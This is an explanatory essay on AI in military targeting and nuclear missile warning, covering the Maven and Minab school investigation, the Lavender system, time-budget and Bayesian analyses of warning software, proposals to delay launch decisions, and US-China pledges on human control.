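CNN's sources said the Pentagon completed the first two stages of its usual damage assessment within a week of the strike, and that these indicated American responsibility. The third stage, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence, had not begun by early July. An American official told CNN that a separate investigation replaced it. The sources said both could have run at the same time, and that Central Command had restricted access to interviews that might have helped commanders avoid repeating the mistake.

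Members of Congress say the investigator submitted a first version in April. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (19 May 2026) quotes Cooper as saying the investigation was "coming to an end". The official who spoke to CNN attributed the delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers. In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released findings.

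By mid-October the Pentagon had not published the report. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, says the report had been nearly finished for months, but advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to hold it until after 3 November at the earliest. The inquiry's interviews and records could settle whether Maven displayed the school as a target, whether anyone vetted it and who dismissed the warnings. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes how Palantir has begun to promote its software as a way to protect civilians.

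### Lavender and the twenty-second check

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call published accounts of Israel's Lavender targeting system from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that the army approved its use although it was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. One officer described spending about 20 seconds checking each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

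At that pace, one officer could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If a tenth of the names were wrong, Lavender would have misidentified 3,700 people. Checking whether the target is a man would catch only the women among them, and would not tell the officer whether a particular man is a militant, which is what the officer needs to know.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its rules required analysts to verify independently that each target was lawful. The army was describing the system and its rules, while the officers described what they did in practice, so both accounts could be partly true. Outsiders cannot check either account because the army has not released records of how long its analysts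 spent on each target.

Time pressure affected the two cases at different stages. If the officers' account is accurate, Israeli analysts had almost no time to judge a new name. The American military had years to correct one record about a building, and according to CNN's sources, the rush came only at the end, when commanders dismissed the warning that the record was old.

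## AI in missile warning and the claim that it gives leaders more time

In the war with Iran, much of the time that Maven saved seems to have gone into striking more targets. Supporters of AI in missile warning argue that it will instead give the president more time to think, by turning raw sensor data into a clear picture sooner.

### The claim and its limit

General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, argued at an intelligence conference in October 2024 that AI can give leaders more "decision space". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* also quotes him as saying that advanced systems "can inform us faster and more efficiently". He added that AI must never make the decisions itself. 404 Media's *Why the US General in Charge of Nuclear Weapons* quotes him as saying that the command was developing AI tools to help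 leaders respond to "complex, time sensitive scenarios".

Cotton also promised "decision advantage", which only one of two rival countries can have over the other, whereas both can have more time to think.

Chambers and colleagues had made a more precise version of the argument, about sensors and displays in general, in their 2019 study for Congress. They argued that leaders could use the time saved by better sensing to consult advisers and compare options, and that a good visual display, like the hurricane models presidents already see, could save more. But in a large attack the missiles' flight time sets the deadline, so they estimated that even perfect detection "would buy only additional seconds or minutes". They suggested that the United States could put reducing false alarms ahead of earlier warning.

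They make an exception for a missile aimed at the president. A few more minutes might let the president escape, and a president who expects to survive has less reason to order a launch before the missile hits.

### What the Pentagon is building

In June, Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses of AI at the Pentagon were "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Some nuclear work continues, such as using AI to protect command networks from cyberattack.

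American warning systems already detect and track launches semi-automatically, and people interpret the results. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is a missile. This fits the advice of Chambers and colleagues, since halving the number of serious false alarms would halve the risk of a launch in response to one, even if leaders had no more time to decide.

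A filter can also hide real missiles. Suppose a filter removes 90 per cent of false tracks and 1 per cent of real ones. In an attack by 200 missiles, it would hide about two, and the officers would still see the attack. In an attack by a single missile, there would be a 1 in 100 chance that they saw nothing. The filter might remove a new type of missile every time if it flies unlike anything in the training data.

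In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, asked companies for software to combine satellite images, radar, video and intelligence reports on space and missile threats. Its *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* call requires the software to display data within five seconds of its arrival, with a goal of two. Alerts must carry confidence scores, and users must be able to see the reasoning and where the data came from.

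Missile defence is the more immediate use. According to Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, operators have to decide quickly where to use scarce interceptors such as the Patriot. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that military leaders also expect AI to play a key role in Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield. Speed is easier to justify here than in a nuclear launch. Because a miss may kill hundreds of people and a false alarm wastes an interceptor, it makes sense to fire on fairly weak evidence. An alert based on evidence that weak would be dangerous if it reached a president as a warning of nuclear attack.

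### Seven minutes gained and lost

In the illustrative budget for a 30-minute missile flight, assessment and briefing take 14 minutes, sending the order and launching take 10, and the president has 6 left. The table shows what happens if software halves the 14 minutes, and then if the deadline also moves.

| | Before | Preparation halved | Preparation halved, deadline 7 minutes earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
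| Detect and assess | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Connect and brief | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Send the order and launch | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Deadline (minutes after the enemy launch) | 30 | 30 | 23 |
| Left for judgement | 6 | 13 | 6 |
| Latest minute to decide | 20 | 20 | 13 |

If AI saves seven minutes in the warning process and the deadline stays at minute 20, the president has 13 minutes to judge the warning instead of six. If the deadline also moves seven minutes earlier, the president still has six minutes but must decide at minute 13, when the sensors have had seven fewer minutes to track the missiles or show that there are none.

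Halving the 14 minutes is optimistic. Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, expects AI to add only small improvements in speed to a system that already detects a launch within seconds. Suppose that 5 of the 8 minutes of assessment are spent waiting for radar, and 4 of the 6 minutes of briefing are spent getting people to the telephone. Software that halved the remaining 5 minutes would save two and a half minutes, and the president would have eight and a half.

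Software might save time by judging from satellite data alone instead of waiting for radar. Agahi describes comparing the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. But a president who acted on that match alone would give up radar's independent check.

Shorter flights leave even less time. Sankaran gives flight times from 35 minutes down to 8. Against a 15-minute missile, the budgeted steps would still run two minutes past the deadline even if preparation time were halved, and against an 8-minute missile the launch procedure alone takes too long.

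AI gives a leader more time only if the deadline stays the same, people get the saved minutes, the AI's errors are independent of the sensors' errors, and rivals do not respond by cutting the warning time.

### Does the deadline stay fixed?

The physics of a missile's flight limits how long a president has to respond, but procedure also helps set the deadline. Once officers can finish a briefing by minute 7, planners may ask for a decision by minute 13 to leave a margin in case the retaliatory launch goes slowly. Each such change would look prudent, but together they could use up all the time gained.

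The harm from an earlier deadline depends on why false alarms take time to expose. Suppose staff need six minutes on average, with the same chance of success in each minute. About 3.6 per cent of false alarms would remain unresolved at minute 20, and 11.5 per cent at minute 13. If AI cut the average to three minutes, only 1.3 per cent would remain at minute 13, so the president would be better off even with the earlier deadline. AI could do this if staff are slow because they have too much data to read, but not if they are waiting for any missiles to rise above a radar's horizon.

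Better information can also create a deadline. Chambers and colleagues imagine a president learning that North Korea is about to move its mobile missile launchers out of their bases to places where they would be harder to hit. The president may then feel pressure to strike within hours. Software that finds launchers faster would create more of these situations.

The claim is stronger for slower crises. Chambers and colleagues think the United States is most likely to consider using nuclear weapons after an enemy has used them in a regional war, when pressure to respond would build over hours or a few days. If planners had 24 hours and software cut the work of preparing options from 12 hours to 2, leaders would gain 10 hours to consult allies and question the plans. Warrior Maven's *Pentagon STRATCOM Commander Says Humans Will Control Nuclear Weapons* paraphrases Cotton as saying that AI could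 help give a president options in minutes instead of hours. That makes more sense for a crisis of this length than for one that lasts 30 minutes.

The largest gain might come before any launch. Chambers and colleagues write that Cold War analysts knew the routine of Soviet nuclear forces well enough to notice when something changed, and that this skill has faded. Machines are well suited to comparing each day's satellite pictures with the usual pattern. Mistakes would do less harm at this stage, because an early indicator would prompt planning, not a launch.

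### Do people get the minutes?

Software can shorten a briefing, but not the wait for a defence secretary to come to the telephone. People may also not get all of the time it saves, because the Defense Innovation Unit wants output that can feed automated command systems directly, as well as displays for operators. In TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal*, officers say that people will always need to be in the loop or at least on it. A person in the loop has to approve an action before it happens, while a person on the loop watches and can step in. If the machine acts within seconds, the person on the loop has little time for judgement.

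Faster software can also produce more to read. The psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in October that reports and images can now arrive faster than people can take them in. Slovic and Lin also note in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026) that a Pentagon review is looking for ways to offer the president more nuclear options in a crisis. If five more options took a minute each to explain, the 13 minutes in the time budget would shrink to 8.

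Extra options may take up time and also change the decision. Slovic and Lin describe a survey of nearly 3,000 American adults about a hypothetical ground war with Iran that the United States could win. Some respondents could choose to end the war with a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, while others could choose a strike that would kill 2 million.

| Option offered | Support for a nuclear strike |
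|---|---|
| Strike killing 100,000, or continue the war | 31.6% |
| Strike killing 2 million, or continue the war | 27.6% |
| Both strikes side by side, or continue the war | 40%, of which 5.1 points for the larger strike |

When survey respondents saw only one of two nuclear strikes, a twentyfold difference in deaths barely changed their support. Seeing both made most supporters of the larger strike abandon it, but the smaller strike then looked moderate, and total support for using nuclear weapons rose. Everyone had accurate casualty figures, so Slovic and Lin conclude that better information cannot by itself guarantee that leaders give suffering enough weight. No lives depended on the survey, and presidents have advisers to argue with them, but the result is still a good reason to be careful with software that generates options quickly.

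Correct information can also mislead. Slovic and Lin describe a hypothetical AI that correctly detects missile launchers moving during a military exercise, and a worried official who reads the movement as possible preparation for attack. Something similar happened during Able Archer in 1983. Sankaran recounts that Leonard Perroots, an American Air Force general, advised against raising readiness although parts of the Soviet forces were on unusual alert. A declassified review called the decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". An AI that reported every Soviet aircraft on alert without explaining why would have given Perroots a stronger reason to raise readiness, while one that showed that Soviet leaders might fear an attack would have supported the decision to wait. Agahi doubts that AI can reliably supply this political context.

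### Are the AI's errors independent?

In the earlier example, a single alarm in calm times raised the chance of a real attack to about 1 per cent, and a second alarm from an independent sensor raised it to about 90 per cent. Suppose that the second "alarm" comes from an AI that reads the same satellite feed. It confirms 95 of every 100 real attacks, but also 50 of every 100 false alarms, because whatever fooled the sensor often fools the software. Its confirmation is then only 1.9 times likelier in an attack than in a false alarm:

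1/100 × 1.9 ≈ 1/53

The chance of an attack is just under 2 per cent, but a president who mistook the AI for an independent source would believe it was 90 per cent. People in the survey modelled on Petrov's alarm seem to have made this mistake.

The Defense Innovation Unit's demand that software show where its data came from would help, because an officer could see that two reports came from the same satellite. But reports often lose this information as they move up the chain of command. CNN reported one such case in September, and nuclear-news' *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026) reprints the story. That spring, an intelligence report said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to CNN's sources, armed Americans were preparing to board the ship, and military planes were in the air, when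 officials looked into the report. An analyst had written it with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

The report reached the commanders as ordinary intelligence, so at first they had no reason to treat it as a chatbot's guess. Cotton has asked for research into this kind of "indirect integration" of AI into nuclear decisions. A president could learn of a crisis through a dozen reports, each shaped by the same model, even if no AI were formally part of the nuclear command system.

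### Evidence that an alarm is false

Sankaran argues that AI could be most useful for raising doubts about an apparent attack. The warning system exists to confirm an attack. Sankaran proposes an algorithm that would look for evidence that no launch is happening, so that officers who suspect a false alarm have more than a "gut feeling" to offer.

Suppose such a program used evidence independent of the sensors, and correctly labelled 80 per cent of false alarms as false but also mislabelled 2 per cent of real attacks as false. A verdict of "false" would cut the odds of an attack by a factor of 40. In calm times, the chance of an attack would fall from 1 per cent to about 0.025 per cent. In a severe crisis, where the chance after one alarm was already 91 per cent, the program would help, but a president would still face about a 20 per cent chance of an attack.

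Its mistakes would also do less damage than those of a program that confirms attacks. If it wrongly dismissed a real attack, the United States might lose its silo-based missiles but could still retaliate from submarines on patrol, whereas a program that wrongly confirmed an attack might lead the president to start a nuclear war. This is a reason to build the program that looks for false alarms first, at least for a country whose submarines are safe.

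Independent evidence may come from outside the warning system. A program that searched launch notices as soon as a radar detected something could have found Norway's notice about its 1995 research rocket in seconds. Agahi suggests that AI could also detect equipment faults by spotting unusual patterns in a sensor's readings.

Scarce data is a harder problem. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key challenge for using AI safely in nuclear decisions. Sankaran would train the algorithm on past false alarms, but there have been few serious ones, and their causes were unrelated, such as test software, a faulty chip and sunlight on clouds. Software trained on them might recognise only those faults. The Defense Innovation Unit favours bidders that can generate synthetic data, but a simulated crisis includes only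 the events its designers thought of.

The shortage affects some tasks more than others. Recent wars have provided plenty of real missile launches to learn from, so AI may become very good at detecting them. But no country has launched a nuclear missile at another, so AI has no examples to teach it whether a launch begins a nuclear war, which is what a president most needs to know. Chambers and colleagues add that cyberattacks or strikes could damage the sensors during a war. A 99 per cent confidence score that engineers measured in peacetime, with every sensor working, may be much less reliable then.

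### Do rivals respond?

Cotton's case for AI rests partly on competition. The general wants to "maintain our edge over our adversaries" and, according to Breaking Defense (2024), believes nuclear command systems need AI to withstand them. The racing argument is that if rivals will have faster systems anyway, a country that holds back will have less time to decide than they do.

The argument holds for one country acting alone, but both countries can end up worse off if both follow it. Suppose two rivals each halve their preparation time, leaving 13 minutes for judgement. One then deploys missiles that arrive seven minutes sooner, hoping to catch the other's forces on the ground. The other is back to six minutes, feels threatened and deploys faster missiles too. Both have paid for faster software and faster missiles, and both leaders have to decide at minute 13 instead of minute 20.

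Rivals seem to adapt in this way, though warning software is not known to be the cause. Schwartz and Horowitz write that Russia is developing hypersonic glide vehicles and nuclear-powered cruise missiles to get around missile defences. Chambers and colleagues warn that such missiles are harder to detect and track, which may reduce the time to respond. Better defence against ordinary missiles can therefore encourage an enemy to build missiles that also give less warning.

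A country whose submarines would survive an attack has less need to decide quickly. Chambers and colleagues recommend making forces and command systems better able to survive an attack, which, unlike a faster launch, does not require a rival to decide sooner.

### Threats without a decision

Some governments might want less decision time. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that automation could make nuclear threats more effective. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. If a machine will launch when an enemy crosses a line, the leader can no longer back down, and the threat becomes more believable.

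Horowitz and Schwartz tested this in a survey of British members of parliament and the public. In the scenario, Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened NATO countries with a nuclear attack if they helped Estonia. When Russia had automated the threat, respondents found it more credible and were more willing to back down.

Answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence of what a government would do. An automated threat would also work only if the enemy believed that nobody could switch the system off, which is hard to prove without showing them how it works. The argument is still worth taking seriously because leaders could be tempted to make such a threat without being certain that it would work.

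The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, or Dead Hand, is a partial precedent. It was built to ensure the country could retaliate if an American strike killed its leaders. It would monitor for a nuclear attack and, if it could not reach the leadership, pass the authority to launch to a lower-level officer. Perimeter was meant for defence and kept a person in the process. Schwartz and Horowitz fear a version that a country could use to protect a conquest, with nobody in Petrov's position to doubt a false alarm.

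In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising a nuclear launch (Shanahan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). Chatham House proposes extending the agreement to all nuclear-armed states. This would rule out the automated threats that Schwartz and Horowitz describe, but it would not give a president more time or prevent software from shaping the warning on which the president acts.

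## Proposals to build delay into strike and launch decisions

Several proposals would give leaders and commanders more time by changing what has to happen before a missile or bomb leaves. Most of them accept a higher risk of a miss in return for fewer false alarms. For nuclear weapons, the main ones compare like this:

| Proposal | What triggers the delay | How long it lasts | Who can cut it short | Cost if the attack is real |
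|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide only after a confirmed attack | Any missile warning | Hours or days | The president, but without a rehearsed plan for it | Silo missiles that the attack destroys |
| Delayed order that the president can cancel | The president's order after a warning | Until more sensors or explosions confirm the attack | The president, who can change the order | Silo missiles hit before the delay ends |
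| Missiles off high alert | Always in force | 24 to 72 hours | Nobody, because crews need that long to restore the missiles | Silo missiles that cannot fire in time |
| Second official's consent | An order to strike first | As long as it takes to reach the official | Waived during an attack | None, if waived |

### Deciding after the attack

Blair, Sleight and Foley (2018), in *The End of Nuclear Warfighting*, argue that the United States should stop planning to launch on warning. The current procedure makes a president choose between deciding how to respond and escaping. They estimate that a president has about ten minutes to leave the White House, and cannot easily join a secure conference while boarding a helicopter. They propose first moving the country's leaders to protected command posts, where the leaders could weigh retaliation over hours or days, knowing much more about what had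 happened.

They also think that presidents now hear about more doubtful alarms. They write that none of the Cold War's close calls reached an American president. But more countries now test missiles, they write, and in the decade before 2018 warning crews told presidents about ambiguous threats several times.

Delaying a strike does little harm only if the targets stay where they are, and a missile that has left its silo can no longer be destroyed there. Blair and colleagues estimate that 460 of the 905 aiming points in American war plans are nuclear forces and other weapons of mass destruction. They would drop those targets and keep the other 445, such as leadership sites, refineries and power plants, which a president could strike as effectively next week as in ten minutes. Anyone who thinks the United States must be able to destroy an enemy's remaining missiles before they fire will therefore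 reject both the shorter target list and the delay.

The change of targets also has a moral drawback, because many of the remaining sites are in or near cities. Blair and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that a president could begin with remote targets or with conventional weapons.

### An order that the president can cancel

*Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) develops an idea from James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD. Under "decide under attack", a president who received a warning could order some or all of the forces to strike after a delay. The forces would wait until more sensors agreed or the first warheads landed; the paper doesn't set a number of minutes. The president would cancel the strike if the warning was false, but if the attack was real, the strike would go ahead even if the president had died or lost contact.

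Letting a president order a strike that is carried out only after a delay would remove one of the strongest reasons to launch quickly, the fear that a president who waits will be dead or cut off before giving the order. But after a false alarm, someone would have to stop a strike that was already set to go ahead.

The following figures are invented. Suppose a president facing an unresolved false alarm would launch at once 5 per cent of the time. An order that can be cancelled is easier to give, so the president might give one 50 per cent of the time. If 1 cancellation in 100 fails to get through, the chance of a mistaken strike is:

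0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005

With the delay, the risk is 0.5 per cent, a tenth of the original. If 1 cancellation in 10 fails, the risk is back to 5 per cent, the same as with no delay.

Falcone and colleagues admit a related weakness. An enemy could fake an attack on several sensors, wait for the president's order and then cut communications so that the order could not be cancelled. They argue that the delay allows time to restore contact, and that other means of communication would still work because no warheads had landed. This is convincing if an equipment fault cuts communications, but less so if an enemy has planned to block the cancellation. The order could instead lapse unless somebody renewed it. That would be safer after a false alarm, but an enemy could then prevent retaliation by killing everyone with the authority to renew it.

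### Taking missiles off high alert

A physical delay is harder for a president to skip than a procedural one. Blair and colleagues write that about 95 per cent of the 400 American silo missiles are ready to launch, and that their crews can start the launch process about a minute after a valid order. They propose switching off the launch circuits inside the silos, so that maintenance crews would have to go back in to switch them on. Another option is to store the warheads elsewhere. Submarines at their launch stations can now fire within 15 minutes. Under the proposals, they would need 24 to 72 hours, as British submarines already do.

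They would also seek an agreement with Russia under which each country would cut its forces on alert to between 200 and 250 warheads over seven years, with no more than 100 on land-based missiles.

A delay on one side can also give the other side more time. Blair and colleagues write that Russian procedure requires the president to decide within two to four minutes after ground radar detects incoming missiles. If Russian officers could verify that most American missiles needed a day to prepare for launch, they would have good reason to doubt a sudden alarm showing hundreds of incoming missiles. In the earlier Bayesian example, this would lower the prior probability of an attack, which would help more than a few extra minutes after the alarm.

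### The case against waiting, and the submarines

The United States adopted launch under attack in 1979 because officials feared that a Soviet strike could destroy American silo missiles before they fired. If the United States ended the option, an enemy would no longer have to consider that the missiles might launch on warning and leave its warheads to hit empty silos.

Falcone and colleagues reply that the fear is out of date. They cite simulations from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of the missiles would probably survive a first strike. Russia would have emptied many of its own silos in the attack, so the United States would have fewer military targets to hit. The simulations depend on assumptions about how accurate and reliable Russian warheads are, and nobody can test those in a real attack.

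An enemy might also exploit a known pause to destroy command posts and communications. Blair and colleagues describe Russian submarines that could fire cruise missiles at Washington from near the East Coast, and say that protecting the command system should be the top priority of nuclear modernisation. Until that work is done, a policy of waiting would depend on a command system they call vulnerable. But launch on warning would not help much against a close-range strike either, since there might be no useful warning.

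Blair and colleagues rely mainly on submarines to answer both objections. They would keep three at sea with 128 warheads each, or 384 in total. They assume that conventional weapons and cyberattacks could deal with 30 per cent of the 445 targets, which leaves about 312 for nuclear warheads. If an enemy sank one submarine, the other two would still carry 256 warheads, enough for about four-fifths of those targets. They accept that an enemy might learn to track submarines without the United States noticing, so they would also keep 40 bombers in reserve.

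The American Defense Department has a different objection to taking missiles off alert, according to Blair and colleagues. In a crisis, both countries might race to put their missiles back on alert, and each could mistake the other's preparations for an attack. The country that finished first might then be tempted to strike.

Submarines weaken that temptation. In a hypothetical example, two countries each have 400 silo warheads off alert, and one gets its missiles ready 12 hours before the other. A first strike that destroyed 90 per cent of the other's silo warheads would leave 40, or 424 if the other country also had 384 warheads at sea. Striking first would cut the threat by nine-tenths without submarines but by less than half with them, and the attacker would still face devastating retaliation.

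This answers the fear of a deliberate first strike better than the fear of a misunderstanding. Leaders in a crisis may not make that calculation, and crews entering hundreds of silos would look alarming in a tense week like that of the Able Archer exercise. Blair and colleagues propose regularly rotating units on and off alert, which might help by making such activity familiar. Ending launch on warning avoids most of the problem because it changes a plan, and reversing that change in a crisis would involve no visible activity. The case for it is therefore stronger than the case for taking missiles off alert.

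### A second official and outside reviews

The proposal by Blair and colleagues would leave the president as the only person who can order a launch. In 2018 the political scientist Richard Betts and the law professor Matthew Waxman proposed a further check on an order to use nuclear weapons first. The defence secretary would certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal.

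Such a rule could stop a president who ordered a strike out of anger or poor judgement. It would do little about false alarms if the president could skip it whenever an attack seemed under way. Without that exception, an official would have to consent within a few minutes, and Blair's account of exercises shows how often officials could not be reached. Suppose each official independently has an 80 per cent chance of answering in time. A rule that names one person would block a justified order 20 per cent of the time. If any one of three people could consent, that would fall to 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent.

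A second official who looks at the same faulty display does not provide an independent check. The official would add most if the job included asking what other evidence supported the warning. A policy of deciding after an attack would leave time to ask, so the two reforms would work better together.

Critics also object that the Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief, and that a president could dismiss an official who refused, though dismissing the official would at least take time and attract notice.

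The Nuclear Threat Initiative, in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), called again for regular independent reviews of how nuclear weapons and related systems might lead to accidental or unauthorised use. Past reviewers could assume that systems mostly behaved as designed, that engineers could test them adequately and that people made the important judgements. AI may undermine all three assumptions. The organisation adds that the people who build advanced AI models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officials don't understand the models.

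A review can find places where a delay or a cross-check is missing. It doesn't delay a launch itself, and it has no trigger that an enemy could exploit. In 1980, a reviewer who asked what would happen if NORAD's filler messages became corrupted might have found the problem before the chip failed. Congress ordered a review of American systems in December 2021, but one review cannot cover software that changes every few months.

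### Expiry dates for target intelligence

Most bombing decisions don't have to be made within a missile's flight time, so a delay can do much less harm. One possible rule would put an expiry date on every record in a target database. After that date, the system would block a strike until an analyst renewed the record with fresh evidence.

The right interval between checks depends on how often sites change use and how many analysts are available. Suppose a database holds 10,000 sites, 1 per cent of them change use each year, and each check takes two hours and always catches a change.

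| Renewal interval | Average time a changed site stays wrong | Wrong records at any time | Analysts needed, at 8 hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 45 days | 12 | 28 |
| 1 year | 6 months | 50 | 7 |
| 10 years | 5 years | about 500 | fewer than 1 |

AI could make frequent renewal practical by comparing new and old satellite pictures, so that analysts need to examine only the sites that seem to have changed. But renewal must require new evidence, because staff reviewed the Minab school's record several times without correcting it.

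A senior commander could be allowed to override the block in writing if a target was about to escape. Overrides would rarely be needed, because buildings don't move, and the position of a mobile missile launcher usually comes from recent sensor data, which an expiry rule would rarely block. Maven's current flags are weaker than a block, because commanders can apparently still dismiss them.

### A pause after grave civilian harm

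In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, Brian Hudson proposes suspending AI software in comparable missions when there is credible evidence that a strike it assisted caused grave civilian harm. Independent reviewers would then examine the data and the approval process, and the military would have to publicly explain the software's role. The idea comes from software engineering, where some teams stop releasing new features once a service has failed more often than an agreed limit. Hudson does not say how long the suspension would last or who could lift it early.

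The harm from suspending Maven would depend on what replaced it. If analysts kept striking the same targets by hand, they would have less time for each one and might make more mistakes. If they used the same faulty database, the original error would remain. A pause would work better if it covered a type of strike, such as planned attacks on buildings, until somebody had checked the data used for those strikes.

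The trigger could also create bad incentives. A commander who expected a pause might rush strikes beforehand, as traders may do before a halt, or delay confirming civilian deaths. An enemy could invent casualties to stop a campaign. An independent body would therefore have to judge the evidence, and do so quickly enough for the pause to be useful.

Hudson notes that the law of war already requires commanders to cancel or suspend an attack when it becomes clear that the target is not military. The Red Cross has recommended retesting or suspending AI systems when doubts arise about their safety or legality. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that influences target development and planning, but it doesn't include an automatic pause.

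### Limits on machines that react to each other

Paul Scharre argued in the 2018 book *Army of None* that autonomous weapons could cause a "flash war", in which two countries' machines might react to each other and escalate before people could step in, much as trading programs did in May 2010. An exchange can halt trading for everyone, but no outside authority could halt both countries' weapons.

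Scharre therefore considers rules that countries could agree on beforehand, such as forbidding autonomous weapons from firing first and limiting how strongly they return fire. A limit on return fire could matter because the effect compounds with each response. If each machine answers with 1.5 times the force it receives, the tenth response is about 58 times as strong as the original shot. If each answers with 0.8 times the force, the tenth response is about 11% as strong. At one response a second, either exchange takes ten seconds, too little time for a person to intervene.

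People could die if the limits made a ship wait for permission to fire while missiles approached. Automatic defences against incoming missiles could be exempt, since missiles have no crew. Crewed aircraft are a harder case, because the ship's computer could mistake an airliner for an attacker, as the Vincennes' crew did. Countries would also need some way to check what each other's software does, and a country could change its software overnight.

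### Agreements that slow both sides

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when one of Khrushchev's letters took nearly twelve hours to arrive. A hotline can help leaders use the available minutes better, though it doesn't delay a launch. It helps most after an accident, when the country responsible wants to warn the other. During an apparent surprise attack, a denial means little because a real attacker would also deny it.

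In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least a day before launching long-range ballistic missiles. Blair and colleagues want every country that launches missiles to give such notice. This would do little harm in a real attack, because officers would still track a missile whose flight did not match its notice.

Notices help only if they reach the people watching the radar. In the earlier example, a single alarm in calm times meant a 1 per cent chance of attack. Suppose that 95 per cent of harmless launches come with a notice and that real attacks never do. A matching notice would make an attack very unlikely, but an alarm without one would multiply the odds of attack by 20, raising the chance to about 17 per cent. In such a system, a lost message like Norway's in 1995 could make a research rocket look more dangerous than if nobody had expected a notice.

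The United States and China have less experience of managing nuclear crises together. After American fighters shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said in *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made such a statement before. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the official Chinese summary made the same point about human control.

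Higgins (2025) notes in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* that the United States, Britain, France and China have all promised human control over nuclear launches. Higgins wants them to go further and use AI to create more time for decisions, with crisis channels to discourage a race to automate.

Some of those channels are now under negotiation. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, and their militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Military officials met again on 2 and 3 November. The American account, in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), mentions discussion of further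 channels but no signed memorandum. Церковный (2026), in *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов*, summarises a South China Morning Post report that disagreement within the American administration had slowed the talks.

### What governments have adopted

By early December 2026 the United States had not publicly adopted any of the main proposals to delay a nuclear launch. The president could still order a launch without anyone else's consent. The Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, testified that it was "increasing [nuclear] options available to the President" (Klippenstein 2026, *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*). The new options could include slower or smaller responses, but each would add to the president's briefing.

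The newest political promise covers more than nuclear weapons. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government had explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

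Bessent's wording would permit an officer to approve a strike after looking at a screen for twenty seconds. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. Such a safeguard might require confirmation of a nuclear warning from a source the AI had not processed, or a recent picture of the target before a planned air strike.
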